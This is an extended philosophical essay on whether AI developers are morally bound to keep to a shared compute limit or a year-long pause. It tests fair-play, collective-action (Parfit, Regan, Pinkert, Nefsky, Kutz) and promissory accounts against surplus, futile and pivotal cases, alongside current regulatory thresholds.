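All of this assumes that the task is necessary in Anscombe's sense, meaning that people will suffer some serious evil unless developers slow down. Few people deny that losing control of advanced AI would be such an evil, but people disagree about whether developers must slow down to avoid it.

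If AI progress soon becomes too fast for governments to respond, as Larsen and Dean fear, safeguards that each company designs at its own pace will arrive too late, and only a joint limit can give governments time to respond. Anyone who favours a hardwired pause or a permanent ban should doubt that one year is enough. If governments wasted the year, the same danger would arrive twelve months later, and it would be hard to call J's restraint necessary.

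Amodei thinks developers can build AI safely without a pause. If methods such as Altman's safety cases work, people can avoid the evil without a fixed ceiling on compute. And if Amodei is right that a pause would favour authoritarian states, a ceiling could leave people less safe than before, so a body that imposed it would work against the task that was supposed to give it authority.

By December the two sides were closer than these positions suggest. Anthropic had delayed a training run and OpenAI had paused some of its work, so both companies accepted that developers should sometimes slow down, but not that everyone must stop at a common level of compute for a year, whatever the state of their safeguards.

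If the necessary task is to have adequate safeguards, each developer must meet the requirement for its own models. The other nine cannot meet it on J's behalf, because their safe models would not make J's safe, so J's compliance is never surplus. The difference between needing enough developers and needing each one is a problem for the necessary-task account only if the task is to hold back the whole field.

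Neither side has strong evidence. Larsen and Dean call their estimate of a year's delay rough, and Amodei's confidence that developers can build AI safely is a forecast by the head of an AI company. J might therefore claim the right to decide for itself whether slowing down is necessary. Kant would reply that people need a common authority because they disagree in good faith about such questions. That reply supports letting a regulator decide, but the regulator's decision doesn't make a slowdown necessary.

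If slowing AI development isn't necessary, an accord whose only purpose is to slow it has no necessary task. On this account, the accord then binds nobody, including the developers whose compliance would decide whether it succeeded. But as Wilkinson reads Anscombe, a bad law keeps its force within a legal system that still protects people. So if a regulator had the wider task of protecting people from dangerous AI, J could have a duty to obey its mistaken order to slow down, unless the regulator's mistakes were so serious that it had stopped protecting anyone.

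## The view that each developer owes a fair share

Wellman needed a principle of fairness in the common rescue to explain why no villager may stay at home while the others fill the sandbags. That principle might bind J without any claim about necessary tasks. If nine developers hold back for a year while J trains a larger model, the nine can complain that J benefited from the safety their restraint produced and used the year to win their customers, even though J's own restraint would have made nobody safer.

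In 1955, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart stated the principle that people who restrict their own freedom by following the rules of a joint enterprise "have a right to a similar submission from those who have benefited" (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy). Under this principle, J owes the other developers the same restraint if it has benefited from theirs, even if nobody needed J to comply. The right belongs to the developers that complied, so they can waive it.

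John Rawls developed the principle in *Legal Obligation and the Duty of Fair Play* (1964). It applies to a just scheme that benefits its members, works only if all or nearly all of them cooperate, and requires some sacrifice from each. A member who knows that the others will keep cooperating may be tempted to share the benefits without doing his part, which is very nearly the surplus case. Rawls held that anyone who has accepted the benefits of such a scheme must do his part even though it would survive without him.

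### What J gains in each case

The principle is weak in the futile case, because the others' restraint has not produced a safer year for J to share. J may still win customers from the developers that held back, but a commercial gain does not by itself create a debt. If most shops in a street close on Sundays for religious reasons, a shop that opens will profit from their closing but owe them nothing. J's lead matters in the surplus case because J also receives the safety that the others gave up sales to produce.

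The pivotal case raises a different problem for Hart's principle. If J trains, the agreement fails, so J gets no benefit from the others' restraint. Read strictly, the principle then gives the other nine no complaint against J, even though seven of them complied and J made their sacrifice useless. A defender can amend the principle so that J owes its share of any scheme that would benefit it if it did its part. The amended version covers the pivotal and surplus cases and still releases J in the futile one. Without the amendment, J's duty in the pivotal case has to rest on its chance of making a difference, which is greatest there anyway.

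If the agreement has no threshold, compliance is rarely futile. Suppose ten equal developers would produce a delay of a year if they all complied, with each contributing a tenth of it. If six of J's competitors comply, they give J a little over seven months of delay. J then owes them something, though they could hardly ask it to bear the full burden while three other developers bear none.

Fairness also binds the developer that joined in January and in December re-estimated its chance of changing the outcome. It had already benefited from eleven months of the others' restraint, and the new estimate does not cancel what it owes for that benefit.

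### A developer that never wanted the pause

Suppose J never signed, and said publicly that it did not want a limit. The other nine comply anyway, and at the end of the year they tell J that it should have done the same.

Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) contains J's best-known defence. In his example, your neighbours set up a public-address system and assign each of the neighbourhood's 365 people a day to run it with records, news and jokes. You have enjoyed 138 days of this when your turn comes. Nozick thinks you need not give up your day, because other people cannot create an obligation by giving you something and then asking for something in return. J could likewise say that it does not owe the nine its compliance, because it never asked for the benefit that theirs provides.

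A. John Simmons offers a narrower explanation, which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates with the example of a well. One resident opposes digging it and refuses to help, but starts taking water from it two weeks after the others have finished. He owes a share of the cost because he has gone out of his way to take the benefit, whereas the listener in Nozick's example merely receives the broadcasts. Simmons thinks that most of what a state provides, such as policing and defence, is like the broadcasts, because people cannot avoid it without great inconvenience.

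A developer can hardly avoid benefiting from a year in which nobody loses control of an advanced model, so Simmons's distinction favours J. But someone can still accept an unavoidable benefit by taking it willingly and knowing what others give up to provide it. J's denial that it wants the benefit does not settle whether it has accepted it, because a developer that wants the benefit without contributing has good reason to deny wanting it. J's conduct is better evidence. If J used the year to repair its own safeguards, or told investors that its rivals' restraint had made an industry-wide accident less likely, it accepted the benefit. If it had urged the nine to resume training, its denial would be easier to believe.

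Klosko thinks acceptance is unnecessary when the benefit is important enough. He requires the benefit to be worth the recipient's effort, indispensable to a satisfactory life, and part of a scheme that distributes benefits and burdens fairly. His main example is national defence, which Grey cannot seek out or refuse but would presumably pay for if he had to. Klosko insists that Grey's obligation comes from receiving the defence, not from this imagined consent.

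J could meet the first condition fairly easily. Suppose J is worth $500 billion and the year takes one percentage point off the chance of a catastrophe that would destroy it. The year is then worth $5 billion to J, which is more than the $2 billion that compliance costs.

The second condition is harder to meet. Protection from an uncontrolled AI system is surely indispensable, but the agreement provides only twelve months in which others might arrange that protection. Klosko's "indirect argument" addresses cases like this. Roads are not indispensable in themselves, but a country cannot defend itself without them, so citizens who must pay for defence must also pay for roads. By the same reasoning, J would owe a year's restraint if nobody could have adequate safeguards ready without it. Amodei denies that a pause is needed, so the earlier disagreement about whether slowing down is necessary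 matters here too.

Klosko thinks fair democratic procedures should settle reasonable disagreements about how to provide an indispensable good. A legislature could provide such a procedure, but an agreement among nine companies does not. His version of fair play therefore binds an unwilling developer much more readily under a statute than under a private agreement. He also concedes that fairness cannot oblige people to support services that benefit only others, so he adds a duty of mutual aid. Most of the people a compute limit would protect are not AI developers. Fairness can explain what J owes for its own protection, but some other duty has to explain why J should help protect them.

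Garrett Cullity's *Moral Free Riding* (1995) instead argues that free riding is unfair because the free rider claims a privilege that he depends on the others not claiming. In one example, elves repair your shoes overnight without asking and leave a bill. You need not pay, even if you are delighted with the shoes, because practically everyone would be worse off if people could generally charge for favours that nobody had requested. Where a scheme doesn't have that problem, leaves its participants better off and faces no legitimate moral objection from the person refusing to contribute, he thinks the refusal is unfair whether or not the person wanted the benefit.

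On Cullity's view, J's dislike of the pause does not excuse J for training. A moral objection could, such as the objection that a pause would help authoritarian states build advanced AI first. But a developer that believed this should want its nine competitors to train as well. If it was content to see them hold back while it trained, the objection was not its real reason for training.

According to Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council of advisers on science and technology, told Amodei and Altman in September to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended "so you can form a cartel". A price-fixing cartel fits Hart's wording rather well, since its members restrict their output and an outsider benefits by selling at the higher price. Yet nobody thinks the outsider owes it to the cartel to sell less. Rawls avoids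 implying such a duty by requiring that the scheme be just, and Cullity can avoid it because such schemes would leave most people worse off if every industry had one. A compute limit also restricts what companies sell, so by Cullity's test it binds outsiders only if the public gains more in safety than it loses through slower progress and higher prices.

### Whether to excuse anyone

Since eight of the ten developers are enough, the group could excuse two of them. But it would then have no margin left.

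Suppose each developer is 90% likely to keep to the limit, independently of the rest. With ten taking part, the chance that at least the required eight comply is 93%. If the group excuses two, all of the remaining eight must comply, and the chance falls to 43%. Even if each is 99% reliable, excusing two raises the chance of failure from about 0.01% to about 8%. The two extra developers give the group a safety margin, and all ten contribute to it by complying. If they decide to keep it, each developer's fair share is to comply for the whole year, and a developer that excuses itself uses up part of the margin the others helped provide.

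The group might still decide to use the slack, perhaps because complying is very expensive and it can verify compliance almost perfectly. It could do so in several ways.

| Method | In its favour | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Every developer has a one-in-five chance | Two developers gain a year's lead by luck |
| Rotation | Everyone carries the same burden | It fails if a single large run defeats the purpose |
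| Need | The places go where they do most good | All ten will plead need, so someone must judge |
| Sale of permits | The buyers compensate the rest | The richest developers can buy a lead |
| A looser limit for all | Nobody gets a special advantage | It may allow larger and more dangerous runs |

A sale would reduce the cost to the developers that still bear it. If two developers paid $2.4 billion each and the other eight divided the money, each of the eight would receive $600 million towards its $2 billion cost. However, the highest bidders would be the developers that expected to profit most from a year's lead, and they may not have the best safeguards. The advantage of allocating places by need is that a regulator could give them only to developers with urgent safety repairs to make.

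A looser limit works best when the danger depends on how much capabilities research the whole industry does. The company in Larsen and Dean's example spends 64% of its compute on such research. If eight companies like it kept to a 15% cap and two ignored the cap, the ten would average about 25%. A 25% cap that all ten kept would allow about the same total amount of research, and nobody would need an exemption. This doesn't work if the danger comes from the single largest training run, because a looser limit would let every developer do a larger run.

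J could not reproduce any of these methods alone. Suppose it held a fair lottery in private that gave it a one-in-five chance of an exemption. If all ten developers did the same, there would be about a 32% chance that three or more would exempt themselves, causing the agreement to fail. A single draw for the whole group would always exempt exactly two.

Each of these methods also gives the other nine something in return for J's exemption, which they would not get if J simply excused itself. Depending on the method, they get an equal chance, a turn of their own, money, a reason they can check or a looser limit.

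### Exemptions in real rules

Legislators already exempt smaller developers, but mostly from duties to report and test rather than from limits on training. California's frontier AI law of 2025 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and reserves its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York's law, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue threshold. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that the company has supported state laws requiring developers to publish their safety practices, but that transparency alone is no longer enough.

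The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A developer can try to rebut the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models trained with less compute. In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, published a much stricter draft international agreement. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require monitoring of runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

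The most capable models use roughly 10²⁷ FLOP, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). If J trains a model at that level and K has 1% of J's compute, K can train one with about 10²⁵ FLOP.

| Rule | Compute line | Position of K's largest run |
|---|---|---|
| California's law | 10²⁶ FLOP | Ten times below the line |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | On the line |
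| MIRI's draft agreement | 10²⁴ FLOP | Ten times above the line, so prohibited |

The revenue threshold exempts developers that probably can't afford auditors and compliance staff, while the compute thresholds exempt those whose models are probably less dangerous. A start-up with rich investors could train a frontier model before it earned $500 million. Its low revenue would be a good reason to spare it some paperwork, but not to let it exceed a limit on training.

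Suppose the limit exempts every company of K's size. K's training then has the same physical effects as if K had exempted itself, but K wrongs nobody, because the developers entitled to its compliance, or a regulator acting for them, have given up their claim. The exemption also covers K's closest competitors, the other small companies. If K exempted itself while they kept to the limit, it would gain an advantage over them in particular, and they would have a stronger complaint than J.

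Whoever writes the rule can also count the companies that would qualify, which K cannot do for itself. A regulator that saw the number of companies of K's size growing could change the threshold or, like the European Commission, designate particular models. K sees only that its own run is small, and every other company of its size could reason the same way.

K's position would be different if the rule's drafters had forgotten about small companies. K could then argue that any sensible version of the rule would exempt it. It should still ask for an exemption first, since asking takes little effort and lets others check the claim. If K went ahead after getting no answer, the wrong would be slight.

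### The complaint that limits favour the leaders

Fairness can also be a reason against a limit. VandeHei and Allen (2026) report in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Sacks said its requirements were "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" and would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use.

The arithmetic behind his point about fixed costs is sound. Suppose K is worth $5 billion and the safer year lowers its risk of destruction by one percentage point, as it does J's. The year is then worth $50 million to K. If K gives up $20 million by limiting its training, it still gains overall. But if it must also spend $40 million on audits and outside evaluators, it pays $60 million for a benefit worth $50 million. The scheme then fails Klosko's first condition for K, though the same $40 million would barely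 matter to J.

The complaint applies much more to the duty to prove compliance than to the limit, because a ceiling on the size of a training run does not constrain a company that was never going to reach it. The sensible remedy is therefore to keep the ceiling for everyone and either exempt small developers from expensive audits or have large developers pay for them.

Sacks objects mainly to where the bill sets its compute threshold. In October he wrote that some ideas in the draft federal bill, which he said Anthropic had written, could be reasonable for "true frontier companies". But he warned that its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026)). Leading models use about 100 times that much compute, and more companies will cross any fixed threshold as compute becomes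 cheaper.

Amodei's stated aims are closer to this than Sacks's charge suggests. His proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier, and Lawfare reports that he repeatedly asks for fewer hurdles for smaller companies. If a bill that Anthropic supports sets the threshold at 10²⁵, Sacks is right to ask why it is so low. One answer, which VandeHei and Allen mention, is that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models, especially those people can download and alter until few safeguards remain. That may justify rules on releasing such models, but it does little to show that K owes a share of a limit meant to slow frontier development.

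According to Townhall, Sacks argued in September that Anthropic and OpenAI hold a duopoly at the frontier and could slow down without evaluators to "police competitors who aren't even at the frontier". If he is right, only two developers matter and the other eight are in something like K's position. But a developer four months behind the leaders could reach their level four months into a twelve-month pause. An exemption for companies behind the frontier would have to end when they caught up, or the pause would mostly change which companies were in front.

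### Developers and countries that are behind

Developers that are behind can object that a uniform limit preserves the leaders' advantage, though this depends on the kind of limit. Under a 15% cap on capabilities research, J would still have a hundred times as much research compute as K. A complete pause would also leave both where they were. A ceiling on the size of a training run, set at the leaders' present level, would let K catch up. Of the three, this helps newcomers most, but it allows more developers to build models as dangerous as the leaders' own.

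MIRI's ceiling is a thousandth of the compute that leading models use, so no newcomer could lawfully train a model on the scale of the leaders' existing ones. Unless the leaders also had to give up those models, newcomers could say that the leaders had used up the safe allowance and then barred others from catching up.

States have had this argument over nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states only the five that had exploded a device before 1967. The other members agree to do without nuclear weapons in return for promises of access to civilian nuclear technology and of negotiations on disarmament. India, which has never signed, has long called the treaty discriminatory. Under a compute agreement, countries that held back could similarly be given access to capable models or to safety research. The exchange would be fair only if the leading countries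 delivered what they had promised.

Some proposals offer rivals much less. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei wants the United States to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to cut off remote access to data centres from there. He argues that a secure American lead would give companies room to develop models more carefully. Whatever the plan's merits as a strategy, a Chinese developer could hardly see it as an offer to share a burden on fair terms.

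These complaints matter because Klosko's third condition requires a fair distribution of benefits and burdens. A developer that carries an unfairly large share may owe less than the rules demand, and under a badly rigged limit fair play may require nothing of it. The developer could still have a duty not to endanger people. J, however, is one of the leaders, and unfairness to K does not excuse J from keeping to the limit.

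## The view that developers answer for what they do together

The argument from fair play is weakest when the agreement fails, because the others' restraint has then given nobody a safer year. Suppose six of the ten developers comply and four, including J, train above the limit. Each of the four can correctly say that if it had complied while the other three did not, only seven would have complied, one short of the threshold. Yet together the four prevented the safer year. Several philosophers think it is a mistake to ask about each developer separately.

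### Parfit on sets of acts

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Parfit argued that an act that harms nobody by itself can still be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people. Likewise, someone may have a duty to do something that benefits nobody by itself, because it is one of a set of acts that together benefit people. On this view, two assassins who shoot the same victim each act wrongly because they kill the victim together, even though the victim would have died if only one of them had fired.

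Parfit rejects the view that each participant earns a share of the credit or blame. He imagines a hundred trapped miners who can be saved if four people stand on a platform that raises a lift. Four people are already available, and a fifth could either join them or save ten other people elsewhere. If each of the five counted as saving a fifth of the miners, the fifth person should join, since twenty lives are more than ten. But ten people would then die unnecessarily, because four people are enough to save the miners. For the same reason, J can't be bound in the surplus case merely because a ninth participant would earn a ninth of the credit.

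Parfit also needs a way to decide who belongs to a harmful set. If the two assassins and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, the victim would have lived, but Astaire did nothing to him. Parfit therefore counts only the smallest group whose members could have prevented the harm by all acting differently, which here includes only the assassins.

This test fails for the four developers. Two of them would have had to comply to bring the total to eight, and any two would have been enough. There are six such pairs, J belongs to three of them, and there is no more reason to say that one pair did the harm than another. Parfit saw the difficulty in a case where five people stand on the platform and four would be enough. It arises in J's case because the agreement has slack. If success had required all ten developers, all four would have had to comply, so they would be the smallest group. The test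 therefore fails for agreements with slack, which are also the only ones in which a surplus case can arise.

One fix is to count a developer as taking part in the harm if it belongs to at least one of the smallest groups. All four developers then count, Astaire still does not, and a fourth breach no longer has the odd result of excusing the other three. But whether J acted wrongly still depends on whether training harms people or only fails to help them. Parfit says that people ought to join a helpful group if they believe enough others will join, and in the futile case J knows that too few will. He also says that people act wrongly if they join a harmful group when they believe enough others will, and J knows that at least three others are training.

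Under Parfit's principles, J need not comply in the surplus case. Parfit imagines a thousand people who each pour a pint of water into a cart that will go to a thousand wounded men in a desert. A latecomer who arrives with another pint when the cart is full has no moral reason to add it, because it would only make the cart overflow. Parfit concludes that nobody has a moral reason to join a group that they believe is too large, or would be if they joined. If J is sure that eight others will comply, a group of nine would be too large. But the latecomer can see that the cart is full, while all ten developers have to keep to the limit over the same twelve months, so all ten could reason as the latecomer does.

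The torture case that Kagan borrowed is the relevant example for K. In Parfit's version, a thousand torturers used to inflict severe pain on one victim each, and now each adds an imperceptible amount to the pain of all thousand victims. The victims suffer as much as before, and Parfit thinks each torturer acts just as wrongly as before. A hundred companies of K's size could be in this position if their training together brought a danger closer. If K trained alone, it would be more like a single torturer who adds an imperceptible amount to pain the victims already feel from natural causes. Parfit was inclined to condemn this torturer too, but knew many people would not.

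Some philosophers thought these arguments revived the attempt to base the duty to obey the law on the consequences of obedience. Klosko (1990), in *Parfit's Moral Arithmetic and the Obligation to Obey the Law*, argued that such theories still faced serious difficulties. So a law that capped training would not obviously strengthen Parfit's argument against J.

### Why Parfit changed his mind

Four years later, Parfit withdrew his appeal to sets of acts. In an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what people do together.

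Parfit reconsidered the two assassins. If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think that his shot would kill, and that is enough to make shooting wrong. If they had agreed to shoot, each was wrong to agree, because his agreement made the other's shot more likely. The only hard case is when they had no agreement and each was certain that the other would fire. Parfit thought that blame might then depend on why they fired.

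Most breaches of a compute limit can be judged in the same way. A developer that trains without knowing what the others will do risks wrecking the agreement. One that privately tells its rivals it will train if they do makes their breaches more likely. Both criticisms can be made without appealing to a set of acts. The hard case is a developer that starts its own run after learning that three others have trained. On Parfit's later view, there is little to object to in this unless the run is itself dangerous.

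Parfit also came to think that the appeal to groups explains nothing by itself. To say who belongs to a harmful group, we must first know whose acts had real effects, and then we no longer need to appeal to the group. Suppose a torturer's nephew presses the button when the machines are already half primed. Parfit could not see why it should matter morally whether other torturers or a natural event such as lightning had primed them.

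His question is a problem for anyone who wants to condemn J in the futile case for what the four developers did together. Suppose the year is lost because a model already in use has a dangerous flaw that nobody could have foreseen. J's run then makes no difference, just as it makes none when three rivals have trained. It is hard to see why the run would be wrong after the rivals' breaches but not after the flaw is discovered.

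### Regan's two-person game

Parfit's draft was partly a reply to Regan's *Utilitarianism and Co-operation* (1980). Regan had shown that two people can each do the best thing available, given what the other does, and still do badly together. His two agents, Whiff and Poof, each have a button, and neither can influence the other's choice. The numbers give the value of each outcome for the world as a whole.

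| | Poof pushes | Poof does not push |
|---|---|---|
| Whiff pushes | 10 | 0 |
| Whiff does not push | 0 | 6 |

If neither pushes, the outcome is worth 6. Neither Whiff nor Poof could have improved it alone, because pushing alone would have reduced it to 0. So if each ought to choose the act with the best consequences in his circumstances, each has done what he should, even though the outcome would have been worth 10 if both had pushed.

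Two leading developers could be in this position. If both pause, things go well, and if neither does, they go moderately badly. If only one pauses, things go worst of all, because the careless developer sets the pace. Anthropic gives much the same reason for making its commitments to delay depend on its competitors. Unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, both players want the same outcome. They stay at 6, the payoff when neither pauses, only because neither can count on the other.

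Parfit thought this problem was too easy in practice, because each person should predict that the other will aim for the best outcome. Even if Whiff thinks Poof is only 50% likely to push, the expected value of pushing is 5 and that of not pushing is 3. Pushing is better whenever the other is more than 37.5% likely to push. But Whiff needs only one other person to push, while J needs at least seven of the nine other developers to comply. If each of the nine is 50% likely to comply, independently of the rest, the chance that at least seven will is only about 9%.

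Regan proposed that each agent should first find out who else is willing and able to cooperate in producing the best consequences, and then do its part in the best plan for that group, given how everyone outside the group will behave. If Whiff and Poof are both willing, both must push their buttons, but if Poof is unwilling, Whiff is a group of one and should not push his.

In the futile case, at most six other developers are willing to cooperate, so even with J they cannot reach eight. Their best plan will probably not include a limit that burdens each of them heavily and achieves nothing, and in that case J may train. But J must still do its part in whatever the willing developers can achieve together, such as sharing safety research or pressing for a law. If no other developer is willing to cooperate, J decides alone what to do.

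The surplus case is less favourable to J under this rule. If all ten are willing, their best plan might be for everyone to comply, to keep a safety margin, or to take turns being exempt. J must follow that plan. However, some of the others may comply only because auditors are watching. J can treat their compliance as fixed, and if there are enough of them, the best plan for the willing developers may be to train. K should look for willing companies of its own size and limit its training if that is part of their best joint plan.

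J can use Regan's rule to work out whom to look for and what to do next, so the rule does more than redescribe the wrong. Its weak point is the first step, identifying which developers are willing to cooperate. A developer's willingness may depend on whether it thinks the others are willing, and they may be waiting to learn whether it is. The philosopher Jonathan Harrison dismissed an earlier version of the idea as either circular or self-contradictory. Regan defends it at length, but Parfit notes that Regan admits the theory cannot fully explain how the agents manage to cooperate. J also faces the problem that a developer planning to break the limit has good reason to look willing until its run begins.

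### What a developer would have done

In *What If I Cannot Make a Difference (and Know It)*, Pinkert (2015) tries to find fault with uncooperative agents without condemning what they actually do. Ann and Ben own factories on opposite banks of a river, with a hundred workers each. Waste from either factory is enough to kill all the fish, on which a hundred people downstream depend. A factory that switches to a clean process alone goes out of business, but if both switch, everyone keeps a livelihood.

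| Ann and Ben | Livelihoods that survive |
|---|---|
| Both produce cleanly | 300 |
| Both pollute | 200 |
| Only one produces cleanly | 100 |

Suppose Ann and Ben both pollute, and each would have polluted even if the other had not. Since Ben will pollute anyway, Ann would only put her own workers out of a job by producing cleanly. Pinkert thinks it would be reckless to require that of her, so he accepts that her act is right. But he thinks she is at fault for being someone who would have polluted even if Ben had not. He therefore requires agents to act for the best as things are, and also to be such that they would act for the best whatever combination of choices the others made. He regards this second requirement as one of virtue, because a person who only happens to do the right thing does not care enough about what makes it right.

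If this requirement holds, then whenever people who know all the relevant facts fail to achieve the best outcome open to them, at least one of them is at fault. In a two-person case, if Ann could have improved things by doing her part in the best joint outcome, she acted wrongly by not doing it. If her doing it wouldn't have improved things, that must be because Ben would not have done his part, and Ben is at fault for that. Pinkert extends the proof to any number of people.

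His view can judge two developers differently even when they behave identically. Suppose that J and three others train in the futile case. If J would have complied had exactly seven others done so, there is nothing wrong with J, which was only waiting for enough others to comply. If J would have trained even then, it has a serious moral defect, although its training was permissible. J could easily lie about which kind of developer it is. A public pledge to comply if at least seven others do, checked by audits, would make J's claim to be the first kind easier to believe.

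The requirement is surprisingly lenient in the surplus case, since J may train while eight others comply, as long as it would have complied if only seven had. The eight are likely to resent a rival that profits from their restraint and assures them that it would have helped if needed. Pinkert's theory gives them no ground for complaint, because it concerns outcomes. Under the theory, K need not comply either, because its compliance would not improve the outcome whatever the ten did, unless many other companies of its size were also holding back.

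The theory is stricter if the developers' choices are spread over the year. Pinkert's proof assumes that agents know what the others are doing and would still know it if the others acted differently. That is impossible if Ann and Ben choose at the same moment, so he relies on expected consequences in that case. J can watch for breaches, but it cannot undo a training run. Suppose J exceeds the limit in March, when all nine others are complying, and two of them exceed it in June. J can no longer be the eighth developer that the agreement needs. To remain a developer that would step in when needed, J has to hold back for most of the year.

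### Helping without making a difference

People who vote for a candidate often think their votes help, even when they know that no single vote will decide the election. In *How You Can Help, Without Making a Difference* (2017), Nefsky argues that they are right. She holds that an act can help bring about an outcome even if the outcome would have been the same without it, as long as the act is not superfluous. An act is not superfluous if, when the person acts, the outcome could still fail to come about at least partly because too few people act in that way. Nefsky has since described helping in this sense as playing a "nonsuperfluous, instrumental part" in determining what happens.

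On this account, J usually has a reason to comply even if the year ends with a surplus of compliers. In January, the agreement could still fail because too few developers comply, so J's compliance helps it succeed. J's compliance keeps helping even if all nine others are still complying in December. It becomes superfluous only when it is settled that at least eight others will comply. For a ceiling on the size of a training run, that might happen in the last weeks of the year, when nobody has time to complete a run above the limit. In the futile case, J's reason disappears once a third competitor has trained, because the agreement is then certain to fail.

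K's compliance never helps an agreement that depends only on the other ten companies, because K's noncompliance cannot make it fail. If every company's restraint adds to a gradual delay, K's nine hours can help, even if they make no noticeable difference to anyone's safety.

Nefsky's account suits the surplus case well because it gives J a reason to comply even when the others are reliable. But the strength of that reason is unclear. If it is 99.9% certain that eight others will comply, failure is still possible, but a mere possibility seems a poor reason to give up $2 billion. If the reason grows with the chance of failure, it is hard to distinguish from the earlier expected-value calculation.

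Fanciullo, in *What is the point of helping?*, objects that Nefsky's account gives problematic results in certain cases, and he thinks it may therefore give us no reason to help in any case. He argues that even if people sometimes have a reason to act when they seem unable to make a difference, it cannot be the reason Nefsky identifies. Hindriks, in *The Problem of Insignificant Hands*, sets stricter conditions than Nefsky. A person must contribute only if the prospect of helping to bring about the outcome is good enough and they can raise its probability to an appropriate extent. J would meet the second condition easily with a 30% chance of being pivotal, and much less easily with a 0.3% chance. K would not meet it if the outcome depended only on the other ten.

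### Taking part on purpose

Christopher Kutz, in *Complicity* (2000), starts from the firebombing of Dresden in February 1945. So many aircraft took part that no single crew made a significant difference to the destruction. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable for what they did together, because each intended his own flying, navigating or bomb-aiming as part of the joint attack. On his view, anyone who intentionally takes part in a collective wrong is accountable for it, regardless of how much difference they made.

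Unlike the bomber crews, the four developers that train in the futile case have no common plan, and each would prefer the other three to stop. Kutz's principle would apply if they had secretly agreed to abandon the limit together. It would also cover K if K had joined them, since a participant's size does not matter. In the surplus case the agreement succeeds, so there is no joint harm to answer for.

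The principle works much better when applied to individuals inside J. An engineer who prepares the data for a run above the limit can truthfully say that J would have replaced her within a week. Kutz would answer that she knowingly did her part in the run, so if the run is wrong, she shares responsibility for it. Kutz explains how responsibility for a group's wrong extends to the people who carry it out, but J needs to know whether the run is wrong.

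The table sets out what each view implies for a developer that knows how many others will comply.

| View | J in the surplus case | J in the futile case | K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit in 1984, with the repaired test | Free to train | Wrong to train if training is a way of harming people | Bound only if many such companies do harm together |
| Regan | Bound by the willing group's plan | Free if the willing are too few | Bound only if part of a useful plan |
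| Pinkert | Free, but at fault if it would not step in when needed | Free, with the same qualification | Free, unless many such companies hold back |
| Nefsky | Has a reason until success is settled | Has a reason until failure is settled | Has a reason only if small delays add up |
| Kutz | No joint harm to answer for | Answerable only if the breaches were a joint project | Same as J |

### Whether rivals form a group

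The competing developers form a group only in a loose sense. Parfit's sets need no organisation, so they can include companies that have never spoken to each other. But a set defined only by its effects cannot deliberate or decide, so it is unclear how it could have failed in a duty. Pinkert doubts that every collection of agents can have duties. He also thinks it unfair to blame every member for a collective wrong. If Ann was ready to produce cleanly and only Ben was not, the pair did worse than they could have, but Ann did all that anyone could expect of her. Similarly, a developer that complied until three others had broken the limit should not share their blame for the lost year.

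Parfit eventually suggested that each member of a group can act rightly while the group acts wrongly, just as people who are each weak can be strong together. He added that blame falls only on individuals. Anyone who accepts this view can say that the four developers together acted wrongly in the futile case, but cannot say that J did.

The ten signatories are more fully a group than the four that broke the limit. They share a text and a stated aim, and they could choose an auditor and decide together who may be exempt. Margaret Gilbert's theory of joint commitment would explain why each of them is answerable to the rest. But they became this kind of group by signing, so a developer that stayed out is not part of it.

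## The view that signing binds, and when others' breach releases a developer

J signed the agreement in the worked case, but that has hardly mattered to the arguments so far. If J trains above the limit in the surplus case, the other nine can object that it gave its word, without having to show that it made anyone less safe or shirked a fair share of the burden. Similarly, someone who has promised to help a friend move house and then hears that plenty of others are coming should at least ask the friend before staying at home.

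### Why breaking a promise can wrong someone without harming them

One explanation of why promises bind is that promising is a useful practice and each broken promise damages it. But people will not stop trusting promises because J broke one, so J's breach makes no noticeable difference to the practice either. Rawls had a better version, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008), in which someone who breaks a promise free-rides on a just practice. On this version, J's duty to keep its promise is another case of fair play. T. M. Scanlon objected that accounts based on the practice misidentify who is wronged, because a broken promise mainly wrongs the person it was made to.

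Scanlon's own account starts from assurance. Suppose J deliberately leads the other nine to expect that it will keep to the limit. J knows they want this assurance and intends to give it, and all ten know this. J must then keep to the limit unless the nine consent to a change or J has some special justification. J's breach can wrong the nine even if they lose nothing. Judith Jarvis Thomson requires an actual loss, but the nine could probably show one. They gave up a year of larger models partly because J said it would too, and J may have taken their customers.

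Scanlon's account has trouble with promises that nobody believes. He discusses a "profligate pal" who has broken so many promises that his friend no longer expects him to keep one. If J had broken three earlier limits, the nine might not believe its fourth promise, and J would seem to owe less because of its bad record. Critics also find the account circular, because the nine trust J's promise only if they think it binds J, but on this account it binds J only once they trust it.

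David Owens avoids both problems by explaining promises in terms of authority. He thinks people often want the right to decide what someone else will do for its own sake, and that a promise gives them this right. J's promise lets the nine decide whether J may train above the limit. If they no longer need J's compliance, they have a reason to release J, but J may not release itself.

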